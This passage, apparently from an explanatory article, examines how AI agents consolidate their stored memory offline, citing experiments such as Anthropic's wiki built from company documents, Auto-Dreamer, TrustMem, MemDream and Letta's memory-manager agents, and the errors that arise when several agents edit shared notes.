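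Like the note about Marta's diet, this one had been false from the start, and the agent didn't fix it during play even after three falls from the same ledge. The example supports a separate pass that goes back to the log, because tidying the notes alone would probably have left the error in place.

It is still a single case, with one described run before the correction and one after, so luck may explain part of the difference. The example also can't show how often a pass finds the errors in a store or changes a correct note into a wrong one. Testing that would require a store with known true and false entries and a count of the changes to each.

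The log also has to contain evidence against the mistake. WorkOS describes another Pokémon agent, built by a developer named Douglas, that spent 1,000 turns in the bedroom where the game begins. It kept pressing a button because its software misread a location in the game's memory as meaning that a text box was open. Douglas found the fault by recording everything and reading it back. If the log had contained only the false signal, it would have matched what the agent believed, and a pass comparing the two would have found nothing to correct.

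### A wiki built from 350,000 documents

Dreaming can also build a new structure out of existing material. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal documents, or roughly 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote, corrected and extended a wiki. The researchers then put 25 test questions to a model and graded the answers against a list of criteria. Qubit gives these results:

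| What the model could use | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| An early version of the wiki | 13% |
| The wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the documents | 53% |
| The finished wiki and search | 61% |

Qubit's reading of the percentages is more likely than the one in some press accounts, which treat them as the share of questions answered correctly. With 25 questions, each correct answer adds 4 percentage points, so a single set of right-or-wrong answers could not produce 13%, 53% or 61%.

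The accounts also disagree about the number 128. Qubit describes 128 successive sessions of agents working on the wiki. РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*, from a Ukrainian news agency, refers to 128 idle periods. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, from a Chinese technology site, describes scaling up dreaming from 2 sessions to 128. The number most likely refers to sessions spent building the wiki in all three accounts, because the material being consolidated was company documents, and a single dream in the commercial product accepts at most 100 session logs.

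The sources also disagree, to a lesser extent, about search. Park and Qubit both report that search alone scored 53%, while IT之家 reports a rise from 54% to 61% when the model used the wiki and search together. The 53% and 54% figures may measure different things. If 54% was the score for search combined with the earliest wiki, then a wiki from two sessions added almost nothing to search. That would fit the wiki's low score on its own at that stage, but IT之家's wording doesn't make clear what the 54% measures.

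The rise from 13% to 48% shows only that the wiki contained more of the answers after agents had done more work on it. Even the finished wiki did worse alone than search did. Adding it to search produced a gain of 7 or 8 points over search alone, which is the fair measure of its value.

Twenty-five questions is a small sample for measuring an 8-point gain. If the gain varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average would be 30/√25 = 6 points, and a gain of 8 could easily be due to chance. The 35-point rise in the wiki's own score would be almost six standard errors, so that result is much more secure. The 30-point figure is an assumption, and if the gains varied less, the evidence for the 8-point gain would be stronger too.

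The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question compared with search alone. Qubit doesn't report the total compute used to build it, but the size of the collection allows a rough estimate. If the agents had read every document once, they would have processed 420 million tokens, and it would take 21,000 questions to save that many. If they had read only a tenth of the material, it would take 2,100. These estimates leave out the tokens used to write and reread the wiki, and they assume all tokens have the same price. They also leave out the value of better answers, which may be worth more to a company than the tokens saved.

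The agents probably did not read everything in one go. Divided evenly, the collection comes to about 3.3 million tokens for each of the 128 sessions, more than three times the largest context window that Anthropic describes for Claude Code. The agents must have read selectively or in stages, and the model could find what they skipped only through search. This may be one reason the two worked better together.

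A second experiment used documents about company mergers and acquisitions. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással" kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports that Claude scored 87% with its wiki and 73% with direct search on questions that required connecting several sources. Portfolio does not report the number of questions, so the reliability of the 14-point gap is unclear. By contrast, Park describes a task on which the wiki had no clear benefit because finding one document was usually enough to answer.

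Together these results suggest that a wiki is worth building when answers draw on several documents. If an answer depends on a contract, a later amendment and an email, for example, a page that already links them saves the model from finding each one. If the answer is in a single document, a search engine will usually find it without the extra work of building a wiki.

None of these comparisons gave search the same extra compute as the wiki. A company could use that compute to build a better search index or let the model search for longer on each question. The experiments therefore support the wiki as a useful addition, but they don't show that it is the best use of that compute. Outside researchers can't easily run the Stainless test because the documents are internal.

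### What came from memory alone

Two other results in the article have appeared in coverage of dreaming, but neither comes from a comparison of agents with and without dreaming. The first comes from Continual Learning Bench, or CL-Bench, a public set of tests for whether agents improve with experience. In its database task, an agent answers questions by querying a database. After each answer, it learns the correct solution and can write notes. Each question begins in a new session, so only the notes carry over.

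In Park's summary, notes raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. The older Opus 5 rose from 0.564 to about 0.82, nearly matching the newer models. This is good evidence that notes help when tasks share a database and its quirks. But the agents wrote the notes as they went along, and the comparison was with having no memory. The agents also received the correct solution every time, whereas a user who gets a poor restaurant tip often closes the conversation without correcting it.

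The other result compares how two models took notes in Pokémon Red over about 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, wrote 413 files in 225 folders, with nearly a million characters, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote ten files with about 43,000 characters and won four. Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, item or character. As the game progressed, these notes went out of date and the model spent more and more time arranging them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out anything it could read from the screen, such as its money or position, and recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out.

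These games don't show that fewer notes lead to better play, because the models are more than a year apart and Fable 5 would probably have played better with any style of note-taking. Eric Thomas also points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that each model played only one game. A proper test would have the same model play many games under each approach, or give Fable 5 the 413 files and see whether they slowed it down.

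Anthropic reports in its launch post that completion rates at Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests with dreaming. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the starting rate must have been below about 17%. The lessons the agents retained included workarounds for particular file types and tools, which an agent might well have saved in an ordinary note during the session. Anthropic doesn't describe the tests or report how the agents did with memory but without dreaming, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the offline pass.

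That missing comparison would also help developers decide how often to rewrite the store. Rereading every note after every session would be too expensive, and according to Qubit, Anthropic's researchers recommend checking most often the notes that go out of date quickly or that the model uses a lot. They advise taking particular care with the text loaded at the start of every session, because a mistake there affects all later tasks. Marta's assistant would therefore check its note about the hotel before each trip, and its note about her diet before adding it to every prompt.

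Deciding what to note in the first place may be easier to leave to the model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the more advanced Claude models did better when researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them choose the content. Those notes were online writes, but researchers have also trained a model to choose what to keep during the offline pass, using its success on later tasks as the measure.

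## Training a model to consolidate memory

A developer can instruct a model to merge duplicate notes and replace stale ones, but can't say in advance which notes will help with future tasks, because that depends on what the agent does next and how it uses what it reads. The developer can instead train the consolidating model by trial and error. The model rewrites the stored notes, an agent attempts tasks using the rewritten notes, and training makes the rewrites that led to better scores more likely.

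### Consolidation by instruction

*LightMem* (Fang, Deng et al., 2025) describes a system that relies on instructions alone. During a conversation, a small model removes low-information words, the system groups the rest by topic, and a language model summarizes each group. The system stores the summaries with timestamps and leaves older entries unchanged. Offline, it lists the most similar later entries for each stored entry. A model then updates the entry with details from the list, deletes it if a newer entry contradicts it, or leaves it alone. Each decision changes only one entry, so the system can make many decisions in parallel.

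On LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, LightMem with GPT-4o-mini reportedly built its store with up to 38 times fewer tokens than other memory systems, or 106 times fewer counting only the online stage. Both figures compare LightMem with the system that used the most tokens. LightMem's two stages together used between 78,000 and 112,000 tokens, about as many as reading a whole history once, which takes about 105,000.

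The offline stage uses most of those tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points after it in three configurations and rose by about 0.4 in two others. An example from the paper suggests a possible reason for the losses. A user plans a trip to Tokyo and two hours later asks about trains to Kyoto. A system that edits its memory immediately may treat this as a conflict and record only a trip to Kyoto. LightMem stores both facts during the conversation, but its offline stage later has a model judge whether similar entries conflict, which can lead to the same mistake.

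*MindMemOS* (2026) also uses prompts, with more safeguards. It gathers recent and older entries about the same person or thing, then has a model look for problems and write a conservative plan of changes. The plan can archive an obsolete entry instead of deleting it. But even following such a plan perfectly doesn't show which entries an agent will need.

### Replacing a whole region

Ye and colleagues introduced Auto-Dreamer in May 2026. It changes both how the model learns to consolidate and what it edits. A fixed writer turns each session log into entries, which are facts about the environment or procedures, and links them to the log. A separate consolidator reorganizes the entries later. The split between fast writing and slow consolidation comes from complementary learning systems theory, an account of human memory.

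In the main experiments, a pass ran every 5 to 10 sessions. The new and recently retrieved entries that it processes form a region R of the store B. The consolidator can search the store, open up to 30 entries at a time and read the linked session logs. It then writes new entries, each citing the old ones it draws on. When it stops or runs out of turns, these new entries form the replacement set S, and the store becomes

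B* = (B \ R) ∪ S,

which means B without R, plus S. Entries outside R can become part of a later region if the agent retrieves them.

Four invented entries from a household robot show how this differs from editing entries one at a time:

| Entry in R | Editing one at a time | Region rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| To cool an apple, put it in the fridge, wait, and take it out. | Stays | Becomes part of a new entry: "To cool any object, put it in the fridge, wait, and take it out." |
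| Apples can be cooled in the fridge. | Deleted as a duplicate | Becomes part of the same new entry |
| To cool a mug, put it in the fridge, wait, and take it out. | Stays, because it concerns another object | Becomes part of the same new entry |
| The desk lamp is on desk 1. | Stays, because it is unrelated | Disappears unless the consolidator writes it again |

Forgetting is the default, as the lamp example shows. B \ R contains none of the four entries, so a fact from R remains only if the consolidator includes it in S. This keeps the store small, but it also means that an overlooked entry is removed, whereas a model that edits one entry at a time would leave it in place. The same loss occurs if the consolidator runs out of turns before it reaches the lamp. The session log still exists, but once no entry links to it, a later pass has no obvious way to find it.

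### Rewarding a good rewrite

The consolidator learns from the reward

r = U(S) + α · r_cf.

U(S) is the task agent's average score on a set of test tasks with S as its only memory. Because the agent can't use the rest of the store, the score reflects what the consolidator wrote, not older entries. The other term, r_cf, is the average drop in score when the system hides a random share of the entries in S. Ye and colleagues weight it by α = 0.5.

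Suppose that an agent completes 30% of its tasks without memory. A useful entry adds 30 percentage points. A duplicate of it adds nothing while the original is there, and a harmful entry costs 10 points. With all three, the agent completes 50%. To keep the arithmetic short, hide one entry at a time:

| Hidden entry | Success rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 50% | 0, because the duplicate remains |
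| Duplicate | 50% | 0 |
| Harmful | 60% | −10 |

The average loss is −3.3 points, so r = 50 − 0.5 × 3.3 = 48.3. If the consolidator leaves out the duplicate, the agent still completes 50% of its tasks, but hiding the useful entry now lowers the success rate by 30 points, and hiding the harmful one still raises it by 10. The average loss is then 10 points, and r rises to 55. If the consolidator also leaves out the harmful entry, the success rate is 60%, hiding the one remaining entry lowers it by 30 points, and r = 75.

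A reward based only on task success would be the same with or without the duplicate in the store, but r_cf differs. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, training without r_cf still improved task scores, but the store kept growing. With r_cf, the store grew at first and then shrank, without measurably reducing task success. r_cf also favors stores that state each useful thing only once, so if a later pass drops that entry, the store has no other copy.

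The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each region, the consolidator produces eight replacement sets. GRPO compares each set's reward with the group average and adjusts the model's weights to make the steps that produced the better sets more likely. Nobody has to label individual entries as good or bad, but training requires many trials. With 200 training steps, 16 regions per step and eight sets per region, the consolidator produces 25,600 replacement sets, and the agent has to try each one on tasks that a program can score. This is possible in a text game, but Marta's assistant can't replay her trip to Porto thousands of times, and most of what it does for her has no automatic score.

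### What training added

Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator, a model with 14 billion parameters, only on ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. They then tested it on new ScienceWorld tasks and, without retraining, on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. The store started empty in each test and grew as the agent worked. The table gives success rates, with the final size of the store in tokens:

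| Test | No memory | Best rival | Untrained consolidator | Trained consolidator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 28.7% | 34.1% (80,918) | 31.4% (5,700) | 41.1% (6,947) |
| ALFWorld | 30.8% | 58.4% (62,947) | 59.2% (6,900) | 60.2% (10,954) |
| WebArena | 44.6% | 52.0% (890) | 46.6% (1,067) | 52.3% (927) |

Auto-Dreamer beat UMEM, its best rival, by 7 points on ScienceWorld with a store about 12 times smaller, and matched it on ALFWorld with a store about six times smaller. Both systems are trained, but Auto-Dreamer's training used ScienceWorld and UMEM's used ALFWorld, so each had an advantage on familiar tasks. This makes the ScienceWorld lead less impressive than it first appears and the ALFWorld result more so.

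The success rates come from single runs, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much the results vary. If the two systems' results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.7 points on ScienceWorld's 660 tasks and 4.2 points on ALFWorld's 274. The 7-point gap on ScienceWorld is then probably real, but the 1.8-point gap on ALFWorld could easily be chance. Auto-Dreamer's 0.3-point lead on WebArena's 117 tasks amounts to less than one task. LightMem and AWM, a system that extracts reusable workflows, both scored 52.0% there. LightMem used a store of about 371,000 tokens, while AWM used only 890, so AWM did about as well as Auto-Dreamer with a store of similar size.

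The untrained consolidator is a better baseline for judging the training because it used the same model, tools and region rewriting. Its stores were already 6 to 11 times smaller than those of the writer alone, so most of the compression comes from the method of replacement rather than from training. Training raised success by 9.7 points on ScienceWorld and 5.7 on WebArena, but only 1.0 on ALFWorld, where the untrained version already did slightly better than UMEM.

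The Auto-Dreamer experiments don't show whether a stronger model given the instructions could achieve the same gains without training. *SkillOS* (2026), which trains a model to curate an agent's skills, compares its trained curator with both an untrained copy and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A similar comparison for Auto-Dreamer would help developers decide whether the training is worthwhile.

LightMem did poorly on the two games, scoring 28.1% on ScienceWorld, slightly below an agent with no memory. These results are weak evidence of how well LightMem works in its intended use, because its prompt is designed to extract personal facts from conversations and Ye and colleagues' version left out the grouping by topic. Fang and colleagues had found that removing this step lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

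In another test, each method started from the same fixed set of experience, and Auto-Dreamer rewrote its store once. It still came first, with 72.7% on ALFWorld and 44.3% on ScienceWorld, but led by only 2.6 and 2.3 points. Ye and colleagues attribute the larger ScienceWorld lead in continual use to competition among entries as stores grow. The agent retrieves at most three entries at the start of a task, so in a large store a poor match can easily displace a useful one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this setup favors small stores, and the methods might rank differently with an agent that could read 30 entries.

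How often the passes ran also mattered. On ScienceWorld, a pass every ten sessions worked better than one every session, every five or every 20. After a single session, the consolidator has little to compare, and after 20 it may have too much to read within its limits. The interval made less difference on ALFWorld, where a pass every five sessions did slightly better than the main setting of eight.

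### Useful notes and true notes

Notes that help an agent complete tasks are often true, but not always. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to find the animal with the longest lifespan and then the one with the shortest. Its notes from earlier sessions named both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived animal. Another note contained a mistake by the writer, which led the agent to try the invalid command "focus on adult adult elephant." It repeated the command 16 times and failed.

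The consolidator replaced these notes with a rule to compare the lifespans of the animals on offer, and the agent finished in three steps. The new note was more useful and less misleading. But the consolidator removed the conflicting claims without working out which was right, or whether each was right for its own session. That is enough when the agent can see the animals. If Marta's notes name hotels in both Alfama and Belém, a general rule to check hotel bookings helps only if the assistant can still access the booking.

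The reward favors a true belief only if the agent would do worse on the test tasks without it, and it can favor a false belief for the same reason. Suppose a website's export button is slow but the agent has recorded it as broken. The agent uses another route that always works, so its success rate rises, and hiding the note lowers the rate again. Both terms of the reward then favor keeping the false note. The note causes harm later, when the other route stops working or a user asks whether the button works.

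The reward also gives the consolidator no reason to keep a true fact that no test task needs. If an assistant's test tasks were all about travel, a note about a severe allergy would affect neither the score nor the loss from hiding entries. The same applies to the date of a statement, the reason for a decision, or a remark that the user wasn't sure. Auto-Dreamer's prompt includes instructions to cite sources and preserve specific warnings, such as commands that the game rejects. But the reward has no term for whether the cited entries support the new one, so training does not directly reinforce the instruction to cite sources.

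In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp, but the two were on different desks. The trained consolidator had replaced accurate, useful locations with entries such as "Step-by-step process for examining an object," and the agent kept examining the wrong desk. The consolidator had learned to write general procedures while training on a different game. The untrained consolidator kept more of the locations and did better on this type of task. Without this type, training would have raised the ALFWorld score by 4.9 points instead of 1.0.

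### Adding a check on each change

Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) try to reward accuracy directly in *TRUSTMEM*. They point out that a correct final answer can hide a bad memory update if the update doesn't affect that question. Their examples from earlier systems include a note that placed Voltaire in the wrong century. In another example, a system called MemAgent was given a list of sample commands for training a classifier, such as "add new email to contacts." It falsely recorded that the user had added an email on a particular date and had a friend named John. A test about classifying commands might never have revealed these errors.

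TrustMem processes text in chunks as it arrives, so it doesn't run consolidation passes in the sense used here, but its reward could be used to train them. After each update, a second language model receives the new text, the edits and the affected entries. It checks whether the update captured the important new information, preserved valid old entries, and added only claims supported by the new text or the existing memory. Its score, from 0 to 1, has a weight of 0.1 in the reward, while task success has a weight of 1. TrustMem also trains on pairs of updates to the same memory, making the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring update.

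Removing the checker's score from the reward lowered the average result on held-out tasks from 66.3 to 58.7, so checking the updates also made the memory more useful. Many of the tests ask about documents, where accurate notes are usually useful, so the result may not carry over to tasks where a false note would help the agent succeed. With these weights, a gain of more than 10 percentage points in task success would outweigh even a drop from 1 to 0 in the checker's score, though training on pairs discourages such updates.

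Yang and colleagues report that 8.08% of TrustMem's updates left out important information, 0.14% distorted an existing fact and 0.01% added an unsupported one. A language model counted these errors using much the same criteria as the reward. On HaluMem, a separate test of memory errors, TrustMem made the correct update 46.8% of the time, omitted it 48.6% of the time and added false content in 0.5% of cases.

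The checker also can't verify that a supported claim is true. It accepts existing memory as support, so if the store contains the false note that Marta is a vegetarian, a new entry that she prefers vegetarian restaurants could pass.

*All-in-One Memory* (2026) traces each note to its source passages and compares those with the passages that contain the evidence for the correct answer. It uses these comparisons to train a model that scores each memory operation separately. This requires someone to first mark the passages that matter for a known question. *KEEPER* (2026) trains one model both to act and to write its own memory, and warns that higher task scores don't establish that an agent retains valid past information better.

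### Questions the store can answer

The closest counterpart to Auto-Dreamer is MemDream, another offline consolidator trained with GRPO. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Before You're Asked*, reward it for making stored facts easier to find. One model writes test questions about weak parts of the store, such as long-unused entries or entries with few links to others. A second model works out why a search failed to find the answer, and a third repairs the store by splitting long entries, combining or summarizing related ones, or ranking unhelpful ones lower in searches. A full cycle takes about 22 minutes.

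This gives MemDream an incentive to maintain facts that ordinary tasks rarely need. In the paper's example, a user's nut allergy and baking preferences are in separate, unlinked entries. A test question that requires both exposes the missing link before the user asks for a recipe. MemDream copies the expected answer to each test question from a stored entry. This prevents the model from inventing an answer, but the test then measures only whether the system can find the entry, not whether the entry is true. If the store wrongly describes Marta as a vegetarian, a successful repair makes that error easier to retrieve.

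On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, MemDream scored 55.1 on F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference. It scored 52.1 without the test questions and the repairs they guide, and 53.0 with repairs but no GRPO training, so most of the 3-point gain came from GRPO. The trained question-writer was not clearly necessary, because questions produced by simple rules were better at distinguishing weak parts of the store from strong ones.

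The choice between demoting and deleting entries had a much larger effect. MemDream normally cuts an unhelpful entry's search weight to a fifth and restores it if later tests show that the entry is useful. When Lu and colleagues had it delete these entries permanently, the score fell to 41.0, 11 points lower than with no repairs. Region rewriting may carry a similar risk, because it removes omitted entries from the store in use. The two results aren't directly comparable, because MemDream was tested on questions about the details of conversations and Auto-Dreamer on tasks where a general procedure often helps. A personal assistant gets many questions about the details of past conversations.

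Other trained systems avoid choosing a permanent wording. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) keeps a record of past experience and trains a model to adapt it when a new task arrives. In one example, the same record produced advice on heating a potato before putting it in the fridge and, for another task, advice on checking where to put a newspaper. A consolidation pass would have had to choose one version in advance or write both. But the user has to wait while the model adapts the record. *RPMem* (2026) and *Consolidator* (2026) train models to combine memories that, like cartridges, are stored as numbers instead of text.

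## Separate agents that manage memory alongside the main agent

Whether or not a model is trained to consolidate memory, the system must determine when it runs, what it reads and which notes it may change. One option is to assign consolidation to a memory-manager agent, a second agent that maintains the main agent's memory. The main agent answers the user, while the manager reads the same conversation without replying and has most or all of the authority to edit the notes. *Memory-R1* (2025) trains a pair of this kind, with one model adding, updating and deleting entries and another answering questions from them.

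When a main agent edits its own notes, as in MemGPT, a single model has all of these permissions, and every edit is an extra tool call while the user waits. A scheduled job such as Anthropic's Dreams takes the editing away from the main agent, but it processes a fixed set of logs, produces its output and ends. A memory manager runs alongside the main agent, follows the conversation as it develops, and usually writes to the memory the main agent is using.

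A memory manager that runs every few steps barely meets the definition of a consolidation pass. It doesn't hold up any request, but it runs while the user is present and can change the notes between two of the user's messages.

### How Letta's sleep-time agents work

Letta released its sleep-time agents in April 2025 along with the research on sleep-time compute. Each sleep-time agent shares memory blocks with a main agent. These blocks are pieces of text that are always in an agent's prompt. According to Letta, each block has a label, text, a size limit and sometimes a description of its purpose. MemGPT had two blocks, "human" for facts about the user and "persona" for the agent's own character. Letta stores each block separately in a database, so several agents can have the same block in their prompts.

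The process has four steps:

1. The developer turns on one setting, and Letta creates both agents. The main agent can write to the user, call tools and search old messages, but it doesn't get the tools for editing blocks. Those go to the manager, which also has memory of its own.
2. After every N steps by the main agent, the software sends the manager the new messages. The default in Letta's *Sleep-time agents* is N = 5.
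3. The manager edits the shared blocks. It can insert text, replace a particular phrase, or rewrite a whole block.
4. The next time Letta sends a request to the main agent's model, it builds the prompt from the current text of the blocks. A change can therefore arrive in the middle of a task, but not in the middle of a reply that the model is already writing.

The main agent never waits for the manager to finish, so it may read a block after the first of three planned edits.

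Besides tidier notes, Letta wanted a faster and more reliable main agent that no longer had to manage memory during the conversation. The drawback is that memory updates arrive later. If Marta mentions her new hotel, the current conversation contains that message, but another conversation that starts before the manager's next run will load the old hotel, and the main agent has no tool to correct it.

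Like the prompts in Letta's sleep-time experiments, the manager's default instructions allow guesses. They describe an expert that consolidates memories, identifies patterns in the user's behavior and makes inferences, according to *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, a post on Letta's forum. A May 2026 outside review of Letta's code, *Letta*, found that a statement in a block doesn't have to link to the messages that justified it. The software can reject a malformed edit but can't assess whether a well-formed one is worth keeping.

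A manager can also fail without any visible sign. Another forum post, *Sleeptime agent not triggering/receiving messages*, reported that some managers had stopped receiving messages from their main agents. Letta fixed the fault, but developers had to turn the feature on again for each affected agent. Until they did, the main agent would have kept using old notes.

Letta recommends an interval of about 5 or 10 steps, partly because more frequent runs add less and less. A simple formula shows how the interval affects the cost. Suppose that each step adds m tokens of new messages, and that the manager must also read F tokens of instructions and existing blocks on every run. It then reads

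m + F/N

tokens per step of the conversation. With invented values of m = 500 and F = 8,000, that is 8,500 tokens at N = 1, 2,100 at N = 5 and 1,300 at N = 10. Longer intervals can never bring the figure below 500, because the manager has to read the new messages at some point. The formula leaves out the tokens that the manager writes.

### Letta's move to files

The documentation for sleep-time agents calls them experimental and possibly unstable, and Letta has since built a different system. Letta's *MemFS* describes it as a folder of text files tracked with git, a program that records and combines changes to files. Files at the top level go into the prompt on every turn, and the agent opens the rest as needed. Letta now says all its agents use this system.

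Here the main agent edits its own memory again, either on its own initiative or when the user types a command. A temporary agent does the background work, which Letta now calls dreaming. According to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, the software starts one after a set number of steps or when it compacts the context window. It works on a separate copy of the folder, and Letta says its changes merge back automatically when it finishes. Letta's *Memory* warns developers not to combine dreaming with the older sleep-time setting.

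Letta has therefore dropped the strict division of authority but kept the background rewriting. The main agent can now correct the hotel immediately, and git keeps a history of every edit, but two agents can again change the same notes.

### LangMem and other implementations

LangMem is a library from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Its memory manager is a component that the developer's program calls with a conversation, not a lasting agent with its own memory. In LangChain's *Background Quickstart Guide*, a message about a dog named Fido produces one entry recording that the user likes dogs and another giving the dog's name. LangChain says that the manager can add and update entries by default, but not delete them. It could reword the false note about Marta's diet but would need permission to remove it.

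Whether LangMem's manager runs in the background depends on how the program calls it. In the guide's first example, the user has to wait for the manager to finish before getting a reply. LangChain's *Delayed Background Memory Processing* instead puts the conversation in a queue and suggests waiting 30 to 60 minutes before processing it. Each new message cancels the pending job and schedules another that includes the new message.

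| | Letta's sleep-time agents | Letta's dreaming | LangMem with a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | A number of steps | A number of steps, or compaction | A quiet period |
| What the manager edits | The blocks in use | A copy of the files | Entries in a store |
| Can the main agent edit memory? | Not by default | Yes | Yes, if the developer gives it tools |
| When a change reaches the main agent | At the next model request | After the copy merges back | When the program next searches the store |

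Each trigger can fail to save some memories. CNOE's *Automatic Fact Extraction via LangMem* (2026), a design document from a software project, describes an agent that used to save long-term memories only when its context window was nearly full. It saved nothing from short conversations, so the project began running LangMem after every reply. Letta's compaction trigger could have the same gap. Waiting for quiet can fail in a different way. In *[Discussion] A recovery mechanism for LangMem's LocalReflectionExecutor to survive application restarts*, a developer reported that the queue was held only in the program's working memory, so a restart during the wait appeared to lose the pending jobs.

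Mastra's *Observational Memory* splits memory management between two agents. The Observer writes notes on the conversation, and the Reflector combines and condenses them. As the conversation grows, these notes replace the original messages in the main agent's context.

### When two agents edit the same notes

An invented timeline shows what can go wrong. Marta's assistant has a memory block that reads "Hotel: Alfama. Porto meeting: 10:00." The developer lets both the main agent and the memory manager edit the block, and an agent that books restaurants also has it in its prompt.

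| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Marta says she has moved to a hotel in Belém. The manager starts a run with the messages so far. |
| 10:01 | The restaurant agent reads the block and books a table in Alfama. |
| 10:02 | Marta says the Porto meeting is now at 11:00. The main agent changes the time in the block. |
| 10:03 | Marta says the hotel in Belém has lost her booking, so she has taken a room in Baixa. |
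| 10:04 | The manager saves a new version of the block: "Marta is staying in Belém and has a meeting in Porto at 10:00." |

The restaurant agent used an outdated address. The correct meeting time is gone because the manager overwrote the whole block with text based on the version it read at 10:00. The hotel is also wrong because the manager never received Marta's latest message.

Letta's *Shared memory* rates its editing tools by how safe they are when several agents edit at once. Inserting text is safe. Replacing a phrase is mostly safe, because the edit fails if another agent has changed that phrase in the meantime. Rewriting a whole block is unsafe, because the last version saved overwrites the others. If the manager had replaced only the word "Alfama," the new meeting time would have survived, but the hotel would still have been wrong. The block still contained "Alfama" at 10:04, so the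 edit would have succeeded and changed it to "Belém."

To catch that error, the software has to check the conversation as well as the block. Before saving, it can compare the newest message with the last one the manager read, and send the manager any later messages. LangMem makes such errors less likely by delaying processing until the user has probably finished.

A lock would have prevented the loss of the meeting time by giving one agent exclusive use of the block from when it read the text until it saved. But the main agent would then have had to wait two minutes to record the change, and a user shouldn't have to wait for background work. According to the *Letta* review, Letta's git storage holds a lock only while saving. That keeps two saves from colliding, but it doesn't stop an agent from saving text based on an old version. In *agent-code-lib 0.8.6*, a library for building agents,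 the background agent skips any turn in which the main agent has already written to memory.

With a version check, each change to the block raises its version number, and a save succeeds only if that number hasn't changed since the agent read the block. The manager's save at 10:04 would fail, and the manager would start again from the current text. Databases use this method because they can repeat a failed operation in milliseconds. An agent has to repeat minutes of paid reasoning, as Escriva points out in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, an account of a memory service built by the database company Chroma.

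The waste rises steeply with the length of a run. If other agents' edits arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, a run of T minutes has a probability of e^(−λT) of finishing before one arrives, so the manager needs e^(λT) attempts on average. A four-minute run takes an average of 1.1 attempts if edits arrive every 40 minutes, 2.7 if they arrive every four minutes, and 7.4 if they arrive every two.

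An append-only queue avoids most of these retries. Letta advises developers to let only one agent make heavy edits and have the others only add text. The main agent would add "10:02: Porto meeting moved to 11:00," and the manager would work this into the block on its next run. The queue should have its own block, because if the main agent adds a note to the block the manager is rewriting, the manager's version will erase it. The manager should also remove only the notes it has processed, since others may have arrived in the meantime.

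Letta's newer system uses git to combine changes. Git compares files line by line, merges edits to different lines and reports a conflict when two edits change the same line. This works well for code, but Escriva argues that it suits prose less well because agents summarize and reorganize it. Chroma first used git for a wiki that many agents wrote together. Of the eight cases he describes, agents gave up on the update in seven because of conflicts or outdated reads, and in the other correctly found that it was unnecessary. The risk is probably smaller for Letta because fewer agents write to each folder, but a merge without conflicts can still produce contradictory notes. If the manager adds a line of tram directions from Belém while the main agent changes the hotel line to Baixa, git keeps both edits, even though the directions no longer start from the hotel's district.

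Chroma now locks each wiki page separately when an agent first reads it. An agent with an older batch of work can take the lock from one with a newer batch. The interrupted agent keeps the edits it has already saved and retries the batch. The wiki may be half updated for a while, which Escriva considers better than throwing away valid work. He found that the resulting inconsistencies appeared harmless when agents made their edits in a sensible order, such as writing a page before linking to it. A retrying agent also has to recognize its earlier edits to avoid adding them twice. In one test, the agent did this using the source identifiers on the page.

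Even a correct edit may not reach every agent at the same time. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing* warns that agents that share a store may search different parts of it, use saved copies, or read it before background processing has finished. Letta says that other agents see a changed block immediately, but a bug report, *LETTA DYNAMIC BLOCK ISSUE*, describes an agent that couldn't write to a new block. The developer's program had attached the block during a run, after the agent had loaded its copy of the memory.

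### A stronger or a cheaper model

Letta argued in 2025 for giving the memory manager a stronger model than the main agent, since no one is waiting for the manager to respond. Its example paired GPT-4o-mini for conversation with GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet for memory. The opposite argument is that merging duplicates and filing facts is simple work, so the expensive model should talk to the user.

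A stronger model may still cost more than a cheaper one even if it runs less often. In the earlier example, the cheap manager read 2,100 tokens per step at N = 5. A model that costs five times as much per token would cost the equivalent of 2,500 cheap tokens per step just to read the new messages, however rarely it ran.

The manager's work is harder for some notes than for others. Any current model can probably merge two entries about the same flight, but the manager has to follow who said what in an old conversation to work out that the vegetarian was Marta's colleague.

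The most relevant measurements come from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), which tested how agents' memories deteriorate over time. One experiment changed the model that writes the memory but kept the model that reads it. In most systems that rewrite their memory, this moved results toward those the new model achieved when it both wrote and read the memory. In systems that search stored text, the change made hardly any difference. So the choice of memory manager matters most when the manager rewrites what the main agent will read, as Letta's does.

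However, a model that was stronger overall could lose more facts when it took over the rewriting. General ability is therefore a poor guide to choosing a memory manager, and a developer should instead have each candidate maintain the same notes and test how many facts remain. Memories with a tight size limit deteriorated with every model tested. Letta's blocks have a character limit, so a better manager may not make up for a block that is too small.

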